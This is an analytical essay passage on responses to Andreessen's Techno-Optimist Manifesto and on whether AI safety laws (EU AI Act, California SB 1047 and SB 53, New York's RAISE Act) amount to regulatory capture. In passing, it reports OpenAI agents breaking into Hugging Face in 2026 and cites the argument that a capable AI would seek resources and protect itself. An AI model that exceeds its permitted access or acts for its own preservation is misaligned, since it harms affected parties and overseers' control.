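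### Optimists who wanted more care

In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver divided the manifesto into about 108 statements and agreed with 84% of them. He thought others were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where it concerns extinction from AI. His score makes the manifesto look more moderate than it is, because it counts a truism about growth the same as the claim that slowing AI is murder. The 17 or so statements he rejected could include nearly everything that matters for policy.

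Mike Masnick, founder of the technology policy blog Techdirt, put his usual agreement with Andreessen at 60 to 70%. In Techdirt's *New Year's Message*, he disclosed that Andreessen had once given the site money when someone sued it, and had later blocked him on Twitter. Masnick shares Andreessen's goal of faster innovation, agrees that technology has improved billions of lives, and finds de-growth ridiculous. But he thinks Andreessen's "enemies" mostly help progress along. He argues that if companies deploy a technology carelessly, people get hurt, the public turns against it, and governments impose harsher rules than anyone would otherwise have wanted. Governments are also less likely to take control of a platform that has a good trust and safety team.

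Masnick's main example is nuclear power. He blames Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for the excessive caution that followed. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before either accident, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with no equivalent in American power stations.

Driverless cars are a better example. On 2 October 2023, two weeks before the manifesto, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise lost its business through carelessness, as Masnick would predict, but the backlash does not always hit a whole industry, since Cruise's more cautious competitor Waymo kept its permits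 and expanded.

Marcus, a psychologist who has founded two AI companies, replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* on the day the manifesto appeared. "I am a techno-optimist, too," he wrote, adding that optimists should work on the risks. He pointed out that Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical study. He also cited airworthiness rules, which have made flying extremely safe.

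Unlike Masnick, Marcus wanted a new regulator. Testifying beside Altman in May, three weeks before Andreessen's essay, he called for a safety review before companies release AI systems widely, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. He also raised the capture problem, warning the senators that badly designed rules might do little except keep out small companies. He concluded that Congress should design the new agency carefully.

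The business press made similar complaints. A self-described techno-optimist wrote in Fortune that Andreessen "lays waste to everything between" his own extreme position and the opposite one, and that ideas such as risk management help a society choose its path. Axios noted that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Meta employs many people on trust and safety. It also thought Andreessen had put the ideas he listed as enemies in quotation marks to signal that they were good ones taken too far. That reading is generous, since the manifesto calls them "zombie ideas".

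### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain (Fortune, 2023), wrote the most developed alternative, *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. He thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at a16z, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, for their comments.

Buterin starts from a position close to Andreessen's. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars and the Great Leap Forward appear only as dips in a long rise, and he thinks even a decade's delay in technology would do great harm. But he disagrees about what caused the improvements. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to stop using the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to pay for research. He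 credits intentional action for this, "not an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". The ozone example supports his argument well because the chemicals were useful and profitable, and no single company had much reason to give them up.

If people have to choose which technologies to develop, Andreessen misses the most important question by asking only whether to go fast or slow. Buterin thinks AI needs special care because it may become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours. He accepts the argument that a very capable system would seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal. He calls the argument speculative but notes that it has survived more than ten years of scrutiny.

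Buterin also fears that AI will concentrate power. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders, whereas an army of robots would obey. The investors worried that regulation would concentrate power, but Buterin thinks AI could do so even without regulation.

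He also ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather give one group a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to let everyone use, or delay it for ten years. An overwhelming majority preferred the delay whichever monopolist he proposed, though his followers are hardly typical. The capture argument is strong against a licence that lets a few companies go ahead. It is much weaker against a delay that stops OpenAI and a startup alike, although someone would still need the power to enforce the delay.

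Buterin calls his programme d/acc, which can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, better indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Unchained, a crypto publication, quotes his complaint that both sides have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". The physicist Nielsen (2023) praised him in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for combining ideas that people often think conflict.

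The difficulty with d/acc is telling defensive technology from offensive technology. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and research on a vaccine can teach someone how to make a virus worse. Better defences also take time to build, so d/acc offers less help if one laboratory is about to produce a dangerous system. Still, unlike a pause or a licence, it gives investors who dislike regulation something to fund.

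### A creed, or a class interest

Historians and social scientists asked less whether Andreessen was right about AI than why rich investors would believe his claims. On his podcast in November 2023, the historian Adam Tooze called the manifesto an American "faith-based view of history". He compared it to Whig history, which treats the past as steady progress towards the present, and thought the manifesto expressed the interests of a small elite.

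Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, also compares Andreessen's ideas to a religion, and finds it ironic that Andreessen counts Hayek among his patron saints. Hayek had mocked the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who wanted a "Council of Newton" to direct humanity's progress, for practising a "religion of the engineers". Farrell argues that Andreessen has revived that religion with markets in place of the state. In both versions, a small, self-chosen elite promises a magnificent future and treats anyone who objects as an enemy of progress.

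Farrell argues in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that both sides are sects that grew out of science fiction, and that their quarrel crowds out practical questions. But calling a belief a religion does not refute it, just as Andreessen did not refute AI risk by calling it a cult. One reader objected that Farrell had described Yudkowsky as self-taught and a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction without addressing his arguments.

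Farrell's economic argument is more convincing. He draws on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's 2023 book *Power and Progress*, which argues that new technology does not automatically benefit everyone. Factory owners used early machinery and closer supervision to get more work out of people, and workers shared in the gains only when they could organise and find political allies. Employers can likewise use AI to help workers or to replace and monitor them. Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's finding that customers receive most of the value of inventions, but a customer who saves $500 a year on cheaper goods and loses $10,000 in wages is worse off.

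David Karpf is a political communication scholar who studies the archives of *Wired* magazine. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Karpf (2023) traces Andreessen's complaint that pessimists are holding back progress to Louis Rossetto, who made it in the 1990s as *Wired*'s founding editor. People could judge the internet only by its promise then, because it was new. It now has a thirty-year record, and Karpf thinks Andreessen's optimism is a "shield" that lets technology billionaires ask the public to judge their ambitions rather than that record.

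Karpf cites climate change, inequality and a16z's crypto investments as evidence against them. He says people wanted more regulation because small investors had lost their savings on crypto schemes that a16z had promoted. That explains public distrust better than a six-decade campaign of demoralisation does. But Karpf's evidence is mostly American. Over the same thirty years, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, and trade and technology contributed a good deal to that decline.

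Karpf also objects to treating technology as a dial that a society can only turn up or down. How AI develops will depend on whether the largest profits are in weapons or laboratory science, and on whether government agencies must check a system for bias before they use it. Under his alternative, which he calls "techno-pragmatism", people would ask how a technology works, what institutions will do with it, and who could change the result. This is close to Buterin's view that direction matters, though Karpf considers the existential danger improbable. He acknowledged that the economics blogger Noah Smith had written a more defensible version of techno-optimism, which Karpf saw as a thorough attempt to help Andreessen out.

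*‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (Bhalla and Robinson, 2023), published in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, said that techno-optimism "simply justifies elite power". The charge may well be true, but it is no more conclusive than Andreessen's remark that researchers are paid to be doomers.

### The AI ethics version of capture

Scholars of AI ethics distrusted both the investors and the people who warned of extinction. In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, answered the letter that asked for a pause. They said its talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm that companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and spreading biased or false text. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training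 data and take responsibility for what their products generate.

Andreessen worried that regulatory capture would produce rules that excluded startups, while the ethics scholars feared that big companies would choose which dangers the rules covered. A chief executive who warns about a hypothetical superintelligence sounds responsible, and a law about it would have little effect on his business today, whereas a law on copyright, discrimination or working conditions would affect it at once.

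These critics also thought the AI market was already concentrated. Andreessen's remedy for a cartel was open source, and Meta was the largest company promoting it. In August 2023, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* that open-source AI would not fix the concentration, because its developers still depend on a few giants for computing power and software tools. They added that companies were using the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

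The British government's AI summit in November 2023 seemed to confirm these critics' fears. Its main programme focused on the most advanced models, and more than 100 unions, charities and researchers complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the people AI affects most. According to Farrell, the technology thinker Rachel Coldicutt organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" under the slogan that AI should work for "eight billion people, not eight billionaires", to discuss communities, transparency and power.

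Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. They remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not show whether ministers planning a single summit neglect one subject for the other.

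Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who tested ChatGPT's politics, shared some of this distrust but reached a conclusion closer to Andreessen's. They had nothing to gain from a16z's portfolio, but they opposed licensing for some of the firm's reasons. In June 2023 they argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because models would become cheaper to train and rules could not contain them. They also warned that if most products relied on a few licensed models, one flaw would affect all of those products.

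### Conservatives who wanted more than growth

The manifesto also divided conservatives. The American Mind's *The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist* came from the Claremont Institute, a think tank that had supplied several of Donald Trump's intellectual defenders. The essay shares Andreessen's low opinion of Washington but calls his optimism "naïve and unproductive". It argues that technology is a means and becomes harmful when people treat it as the highest good. Washing machines and cars freed people for other work, it says, but people with smartphones may be more distracted and less fulfilled than their grandparents. In its view, more growth will not help a society that does not know what growth is for.

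The essay also disputes the idea that venture capitalists produce most innovation. It credits federal research with the internet, the microchip, satellites and nuclear power, an argument it borrows from Wells King, a conservative critic of free-market orthodoxy. The microchip is a poor example, because engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented it, although the government was their most important early customer. But the argument fits Andreessen, who wrote Mosaic at a federally funded computing centre at the University of Illinois.

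Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted an AI regulator because he did not trust Silicon Valley. In September 2023, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license the most advanced AI models. Marc Andreessen opposed such a regulator because he thought Silicon Valley's largest companies would control it.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who had just published *The Conservative Futurist*, took the other side. In the introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis (2023) said he had yet to find a word of the manifesto he disagreed with. The split was between conservatives who wanted markets left alone and those who thought markets could damage families and communities, and an alliance between investors and the right would have to include both groups.

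### Investors for and against

Bloomberg named Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and the investor Steven Sinofsky as prominent admirers of the manifesto. All three had ties to Andreessen. Andreessen and Lütke sat on Coinbase's board, and Sinofsky was a board partner at a16z. Their praise may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the wider industry thought. Support from people outside the firm's circle, such as the economist Robin Hanson, is a little more informative.

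Another investor, Ian Hogarth, had already called on governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI" in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay. He had invested in more than 50 AI startups, including Anthropic, but he objected that a few companies were taking an enormous risk without democratic oversight. He suggested, among other things, moving the most dangerous research into a single secure facility under government control. His views were closer to the safety researchers' than those of the other critics discussed here, and in June Britain appointed him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. As an investor in AI startups, he had little to gain from a slowdown, so greed can't easily explain all support for regulation.

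In November 2023, about 35 venture capital firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments to encourage responsible AI in the companies they backed. a16z did not sign. The commitments were not enforceable, so the firms gave up little by signing, but their signatures showed that many investors did not regard "risk management" as an enemy.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, opposed the pause and wanted companies to release AI gradually and learn from its use. His own AI company, Inflection, joined other companies in making safety promises to the White House in July 2023. In his 2025 book *Superagency*, he calls himself a "bloomer", an optimist who accepts some government involvement, unlike "zoomers", who want as little as possible.

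Vinod Khosla agreed with Andreessen about the risk of extinction from AI but disagreed with him about open-source models. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism for endangering AI's benefits. In March 2024 he quarrelled with Andreessen on X over whether American companies should publish their most capable models. Khosla feared that China would use any models that American companies published. Andreessen accused him of lobbying against open-source AI, and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI really resembled the atomic bomb, OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep the technology from Chinese spies.

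## Who has gained from AI rules: testing the capture claim

When Andreessen predicted in June 2023 that AI safety rules would end in a cartel, hardly any such rules existed. Since then the European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, and a stricter California bill has failed. The companies' letters and lobbying documents show what they wanted, so we can now test the prediction on AI rules as well as on banking and telephone regulation.

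### What would count as proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, both of Harvard, think people allege regulatory capture far more often than they show it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

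A company's motive to seek a rule is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove capture. Neither does the company's profit from the rule, since almost any rule makes somebody richer. Carpenter and Moss think the old regulation of American airlines comes closer to proven capture than any other American case, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action incomplete.

The hardest part of testing for capture is defining the public interest. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, points out that the usual definition of capture assumes we already know what the public interest is. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests checking whether policy has drifted from the statutes Congress has passed. That works for an agency that neglects its job, but most arguments about AI are over what the statute should be. The best substitute for an existing statute is probably the declared aim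 of the bills, which is to make a catastrophe less likely without burdening competition more than that requires. Anyone who thinks the danger is zero, as Andreessen does, will find any burden too heavy, so people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about capture too.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose B is the net benefit of a rule to the public, compared with having no rule:

- Under weak capture, B is smaller than it could have been but still above zero. The remedy is to improve the rule.
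- Under strong capture, B is below zero, and the public would be better off if the government repealed the rule or started again.

The cartel Andreessen warns of would be strong capture. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that the older and more extreme diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them".

Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, which Andreessen's essay leaves out. In corrosive capture, companies get a rule weakened, left unenforced or overridden, rather than acquiring one to keep out competitors. Sometimes they do this through preemption, in which a federal rule blocks states from applying their own. Carpenter and Moss think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades were of this kind. They also suspect it is easier to organise, since a whole industry can agree on wanting lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry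 helps some companies and hurts others.

### What OpenAI wanted from Brussels

Two weeks after Andreessen's essay appeared, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) presented evidence of what OpenAI had been asking for in private, drawn from European Commission records that *TIME* had obtained through freedom of information requests. At the time, Altman was touring world capitals and calling for regulation.

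In 2022 the EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts demanding requirements, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. That June three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that the category would include general-purpose systems. In September the company sent a seven-page paper in which it wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". OpenAI asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have covered any system whose text or pictures people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

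The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. It gave "foundation models" a separate, shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for."

The records are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted and did. Its effect is harder to judge, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. It is also unclear whether the public lost. A chatbot that helps with birthday poems doesn't need the controls we would want on software that screens job applicants, and a company should be able to repair a dangerous fault quickly. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views. If this was capture, it was the corrosive kind, which weakens regulation. OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, after spending the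 previous year asking Europe for less regulation.

The records contain only the request for light rules, but a defender of Andreessen could reply that the two requests are consistent, since a company may want light rules for the products it already sells and a high barrier to entry for the next ones. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, pointed to a different inconsistency, saying that OpenAI boasted of its precautions but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

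The rules that OpenAI avoided remained for other companies. Microsoft and Google argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, or roughly 5 to 9% of the price in total. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A startup that sells a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's model would pay these costs instead of OpenAI. The biggest companies can therefore burden small ones by getting a rule narrowed, even without a licensing requirement.

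Startups lobbied in Brussels too. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts, two of whom independently raised Mistral, a French company backed by a16z. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped found Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

In the final Act, passed in 2024, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork below that threshold, but not from the duties above it. Few models had crossed the threshold in 2023, but Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Altman's threshold had the same problem, and it will get worse here unless the Commission raises the threshold.

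In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral chose to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act, and Meta refused. If the code were designed to protect incumbents, we would not expect Mistral to sign and Meta to stay out. But that same month Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

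### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to regulate catastrophic AI risk. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. If a developer broke these rules and the model caused serious harm as a result, the state could have fined it up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

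OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as a16z did, although on Andreessen's theory the largest companies should have supported it. OpenAI wrote that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Musk supported the bill, even though it was likely to cover his company xAI.

Anthropic came closest among the leading laboratories to supporting the bill. In July it asked the legislature to remove a planned new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. The legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the penalties. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Asking legislators to remove the agency fits a company that mainly wanted to keep its own costs down better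 than one that hoped to use a regulator to keep out competitors.

The investors had a better argument about open models. A startup below the threshold would have had no duties under SB 1047, but many startups build on models that larger companies give away. If Meta had stopped publishing its models because it feared liability for what others did with them, those startups would have suffered even though the bill exempted them. The legislature tried to limit the problem by making a company that spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. Nobody can know whether Meta would have stopped, because Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

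Newsom's reason was almost the opposite of the investors'. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. Andreessen publicly thanked him.

Carpenter and Moss's test also applies to the veto. The companies wanted the bill stopped and worked to stop it, and it did not become law even though both houses had passed it. But several Democratic members of Congress and some academic researchers also opposed it, and a governor who answers to voters made the decision. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections and elected officials is less likely to be capture than the same change made quietly inside an agency. The veto looks like successful lobbying, but to call it capture, one would also have to show that the bill was good for the public.

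In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53. It keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All developers above the computing threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish some information when they release a model. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not require audits.

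New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most capable models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anjney Midha of a16z called it stupid. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, objected that the state could impose large fines for minor technical violations, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The amended Act uses SB 53's revenue threshold, lowers the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect in January 2027.

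| Bill | Who had the main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with EU or federal commitments to count | Critical |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53, after amendments | Critical of the first version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Opposed |

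The objection about fixed costs looks weaker with these numbers. Suppose that complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year, which is probably too high for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The larger company still has an advantage, but the smaller one is also a substantial business, and a startup with ten employees pays nothing.

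One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said a large company could gain from a law like this by asking the state to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's endorsement fits this description well, since the company said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. But the competitors that would have to catch up are other companies with revenue above half a billion dollars, and most of them had already published safety plans too.

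The revenue threshold also leaves a gap in safety. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded with money from a16z and others, has raised billions of dollars without selling a product. However dangerous its models might be, it would escape the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold. A rule meant only to prevent catastrophe would depend on the model, not on sales. In that respect the laws are more lenient towards well-funded startups than safety justifies, so if they depart from the public interest, they do so in the investors' favour.

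None of these three bills would have required developers to get permission before releasing a model, so none created the "government-blessed" vendors that Andreessen's essay described. In September 2026 David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". If he is right, the market became concentrated in three years without federal licensing. The cost of computing and talent explains that concentration much better than California's paperwork requirements do.

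### What researchers have found

The fullest study of capture in AI policy is by Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked what the public needed from AI regulation, what companies wanted and how companies tried to get it, and then sorted the answers by the type of influence described.

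Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They did worry about capture, but mainly that it would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three mentioned companies using rules to limit competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The channels of influence they mentioned most were agenda-setting (15 interviews) and ordinary lobbying (13). For example, companies tell officials that regulation would make the US lose a race with China, or they present their own safety policies as the natural starting point for a law.

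The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was, which is the difficulty that Carpenter and Moss describe. They suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that nearly all the interviewees shared.

The study is limited by its sample, which excluded people who worked for companies that develop general-purpose models. People from advocacy groups may also be quicker to notice weak rules than to notice lost startups, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on the most capable models. Still, Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some capture accusations that seemed to serve the accusers' own interests, citing Andreessen and a16z among their examples, alongside Altman and LeCun.

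*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a later legal paper, gives the investors' worry more support. It warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise ask those companies for it. Wei and colleagues described nearly the same dependence on companies' expertise, but most of their interviewees expected it to make the rules too weak.

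The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses Yandle's theory to argue that sincere "Baptist" groups teach legislators to see a new technology mainly through its dangers, and that industry lobbyists then work on the details. This claim is subtler than Andreessen's because it doesn't require anyone to be naive. The groups may be right about the dangers, and the bias arises because legislators knew little about the subject before hearing from them.

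*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that AI's competitors in other industries could capture a central regulator, a possibility both sides had mostly overlooked. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all lose income to AI, and the regulator would give them a place to fight it. The paper also notes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones, which weakens the idea that they need a licensing agency.

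Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety research, including evaluations and benchmarks, to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If so, invoking safety helps companies avoid rules, whereas Andreessen thought it would help them obtain rules.

### Sacks against Anthropic, October 2025

Sacks made the capture charge part of the White House's official rhetoric. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on a podcast in May 2025 that job losses and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic exaggerated them for headlines and had an agenda.

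In October Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that he wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

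On 14 October, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO Refutes Inaccurate Claims From Trump's AI Czar* quotes his belief that the company and the administration "want the same thing", which was for AI to benefit Americans and for the country to keep its lead. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic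 had proposed an early version of this exemption. He wrote that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance, and that Hoffman defended the company.

Amodei's answer about startups is strong on SB 53 but weaker as a general defence, because a company can value startups as customers and still not want one to become a competitor.

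Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills is also hard to support. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as faked images, hiring and chatbots for children. Wiener had started work on SB 1047 before Anthropic took a position on it, and Clark had criticised New York's bill only four months before Sacks's post. Anthropic did help SB 53 by endorsing it, and it opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

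Sacks was a venture capitalist with a stake in the rules he complained about, but the main weakness of his accusation is that he named a motive and a result without citing any legal provision that harmed a startup.

### The charge returns in 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that the best way to slow down is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", since some would not cooperate voluntarily. He also wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside the laboratories, and he asked the government to help competitors discuss their pace without breaking antitrust law.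 Altman agreed within a day.

Sacks answered on 13 September with what is probably the best short statement of the capture charge. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints, he told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that, as the frontier, they needed nobody's permission. They should "stop pretending" that the government had to suspend antitrust law, that they needed an approval process, or that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent. He argued that they already had good commercial reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits. If they demanded their preferred rules first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

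Sacks's argument assumes that only two companies matter. If Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese laboratory is close behind, a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Economists have long recognised the same problem in fishing, where people who all want to save the fish may still need a rule, because one who stops fishing only leaves more for the others. Sacks also told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it", but he doesn't address antitrust law, which in most industries forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei had asked for the government's help for that reason.

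Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) treats Amodei's remark that "for antitrust reasons, it's helpful for the U.S. government to mediate" as the strongest evidence against him. Two dominant companies that jointly produce less can charge more, whatever their reasons. Slower training would also save them billions of dollars. But Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that a slower pace could let rivals narrow Anthropic's lead.

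Which effect is larger depends on whom the rule binds. According to Townhall, Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders paused for four months, Meta would catch up, which a cartel would not want. If everyone paused, the government would be protecting the four-month gap. Amodei's plan to cover all American frontier companies is closer to the second case, though a company well behind the frontier could keep advancing until the plan covered it.

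Townhall also rightly notes that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability for harm grows with the number of people who use a product. A large company therefore has reason to prefer audits to liability, and Townhall reports that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability. But leaving liability out is different from asking for immunity, and audits can prevent accidents that no court award could make up for.

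Several critics attacked the evaluators. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. Such family ties would be unacceptable between a bank and its auditor, and they are a good reason for governments to choose evaluators themselves, but they do not show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic or hard on its competitors. Townhall goes further and suggests that the same network of donors lies behind Coxon's resignation and the attention it received. Its evidence is a list of who funded whom, including a scholarship Coxon took in 2022, which shows that these people had connections but not that they planned anything together.

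A PJ Media column, *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), connected the new proposals directly to Andreessen. The columnist had "heard this tale before" and recalled Andreessen's account of meetings in which Biden officials allegedly told him that AI would belong to two or three companies working with the government.

At the end of November, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amodei published a second essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises his principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or the testers they license would examine it. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would also limit how fast AI systems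 could improve themselves. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

This is much closer to what Andreessen warned of than SB 53 was. A government that can block a model has something like a licensing system, even if developers don't have to apply for a licence. Sacks had warned of this in August, when he called an earlier proposal for a federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Delays do hurt small companies more. A six-month wait would use up half the remaining money of a startup with a year's funding, while Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. But the first models to face a block would probably come from the leading companies.

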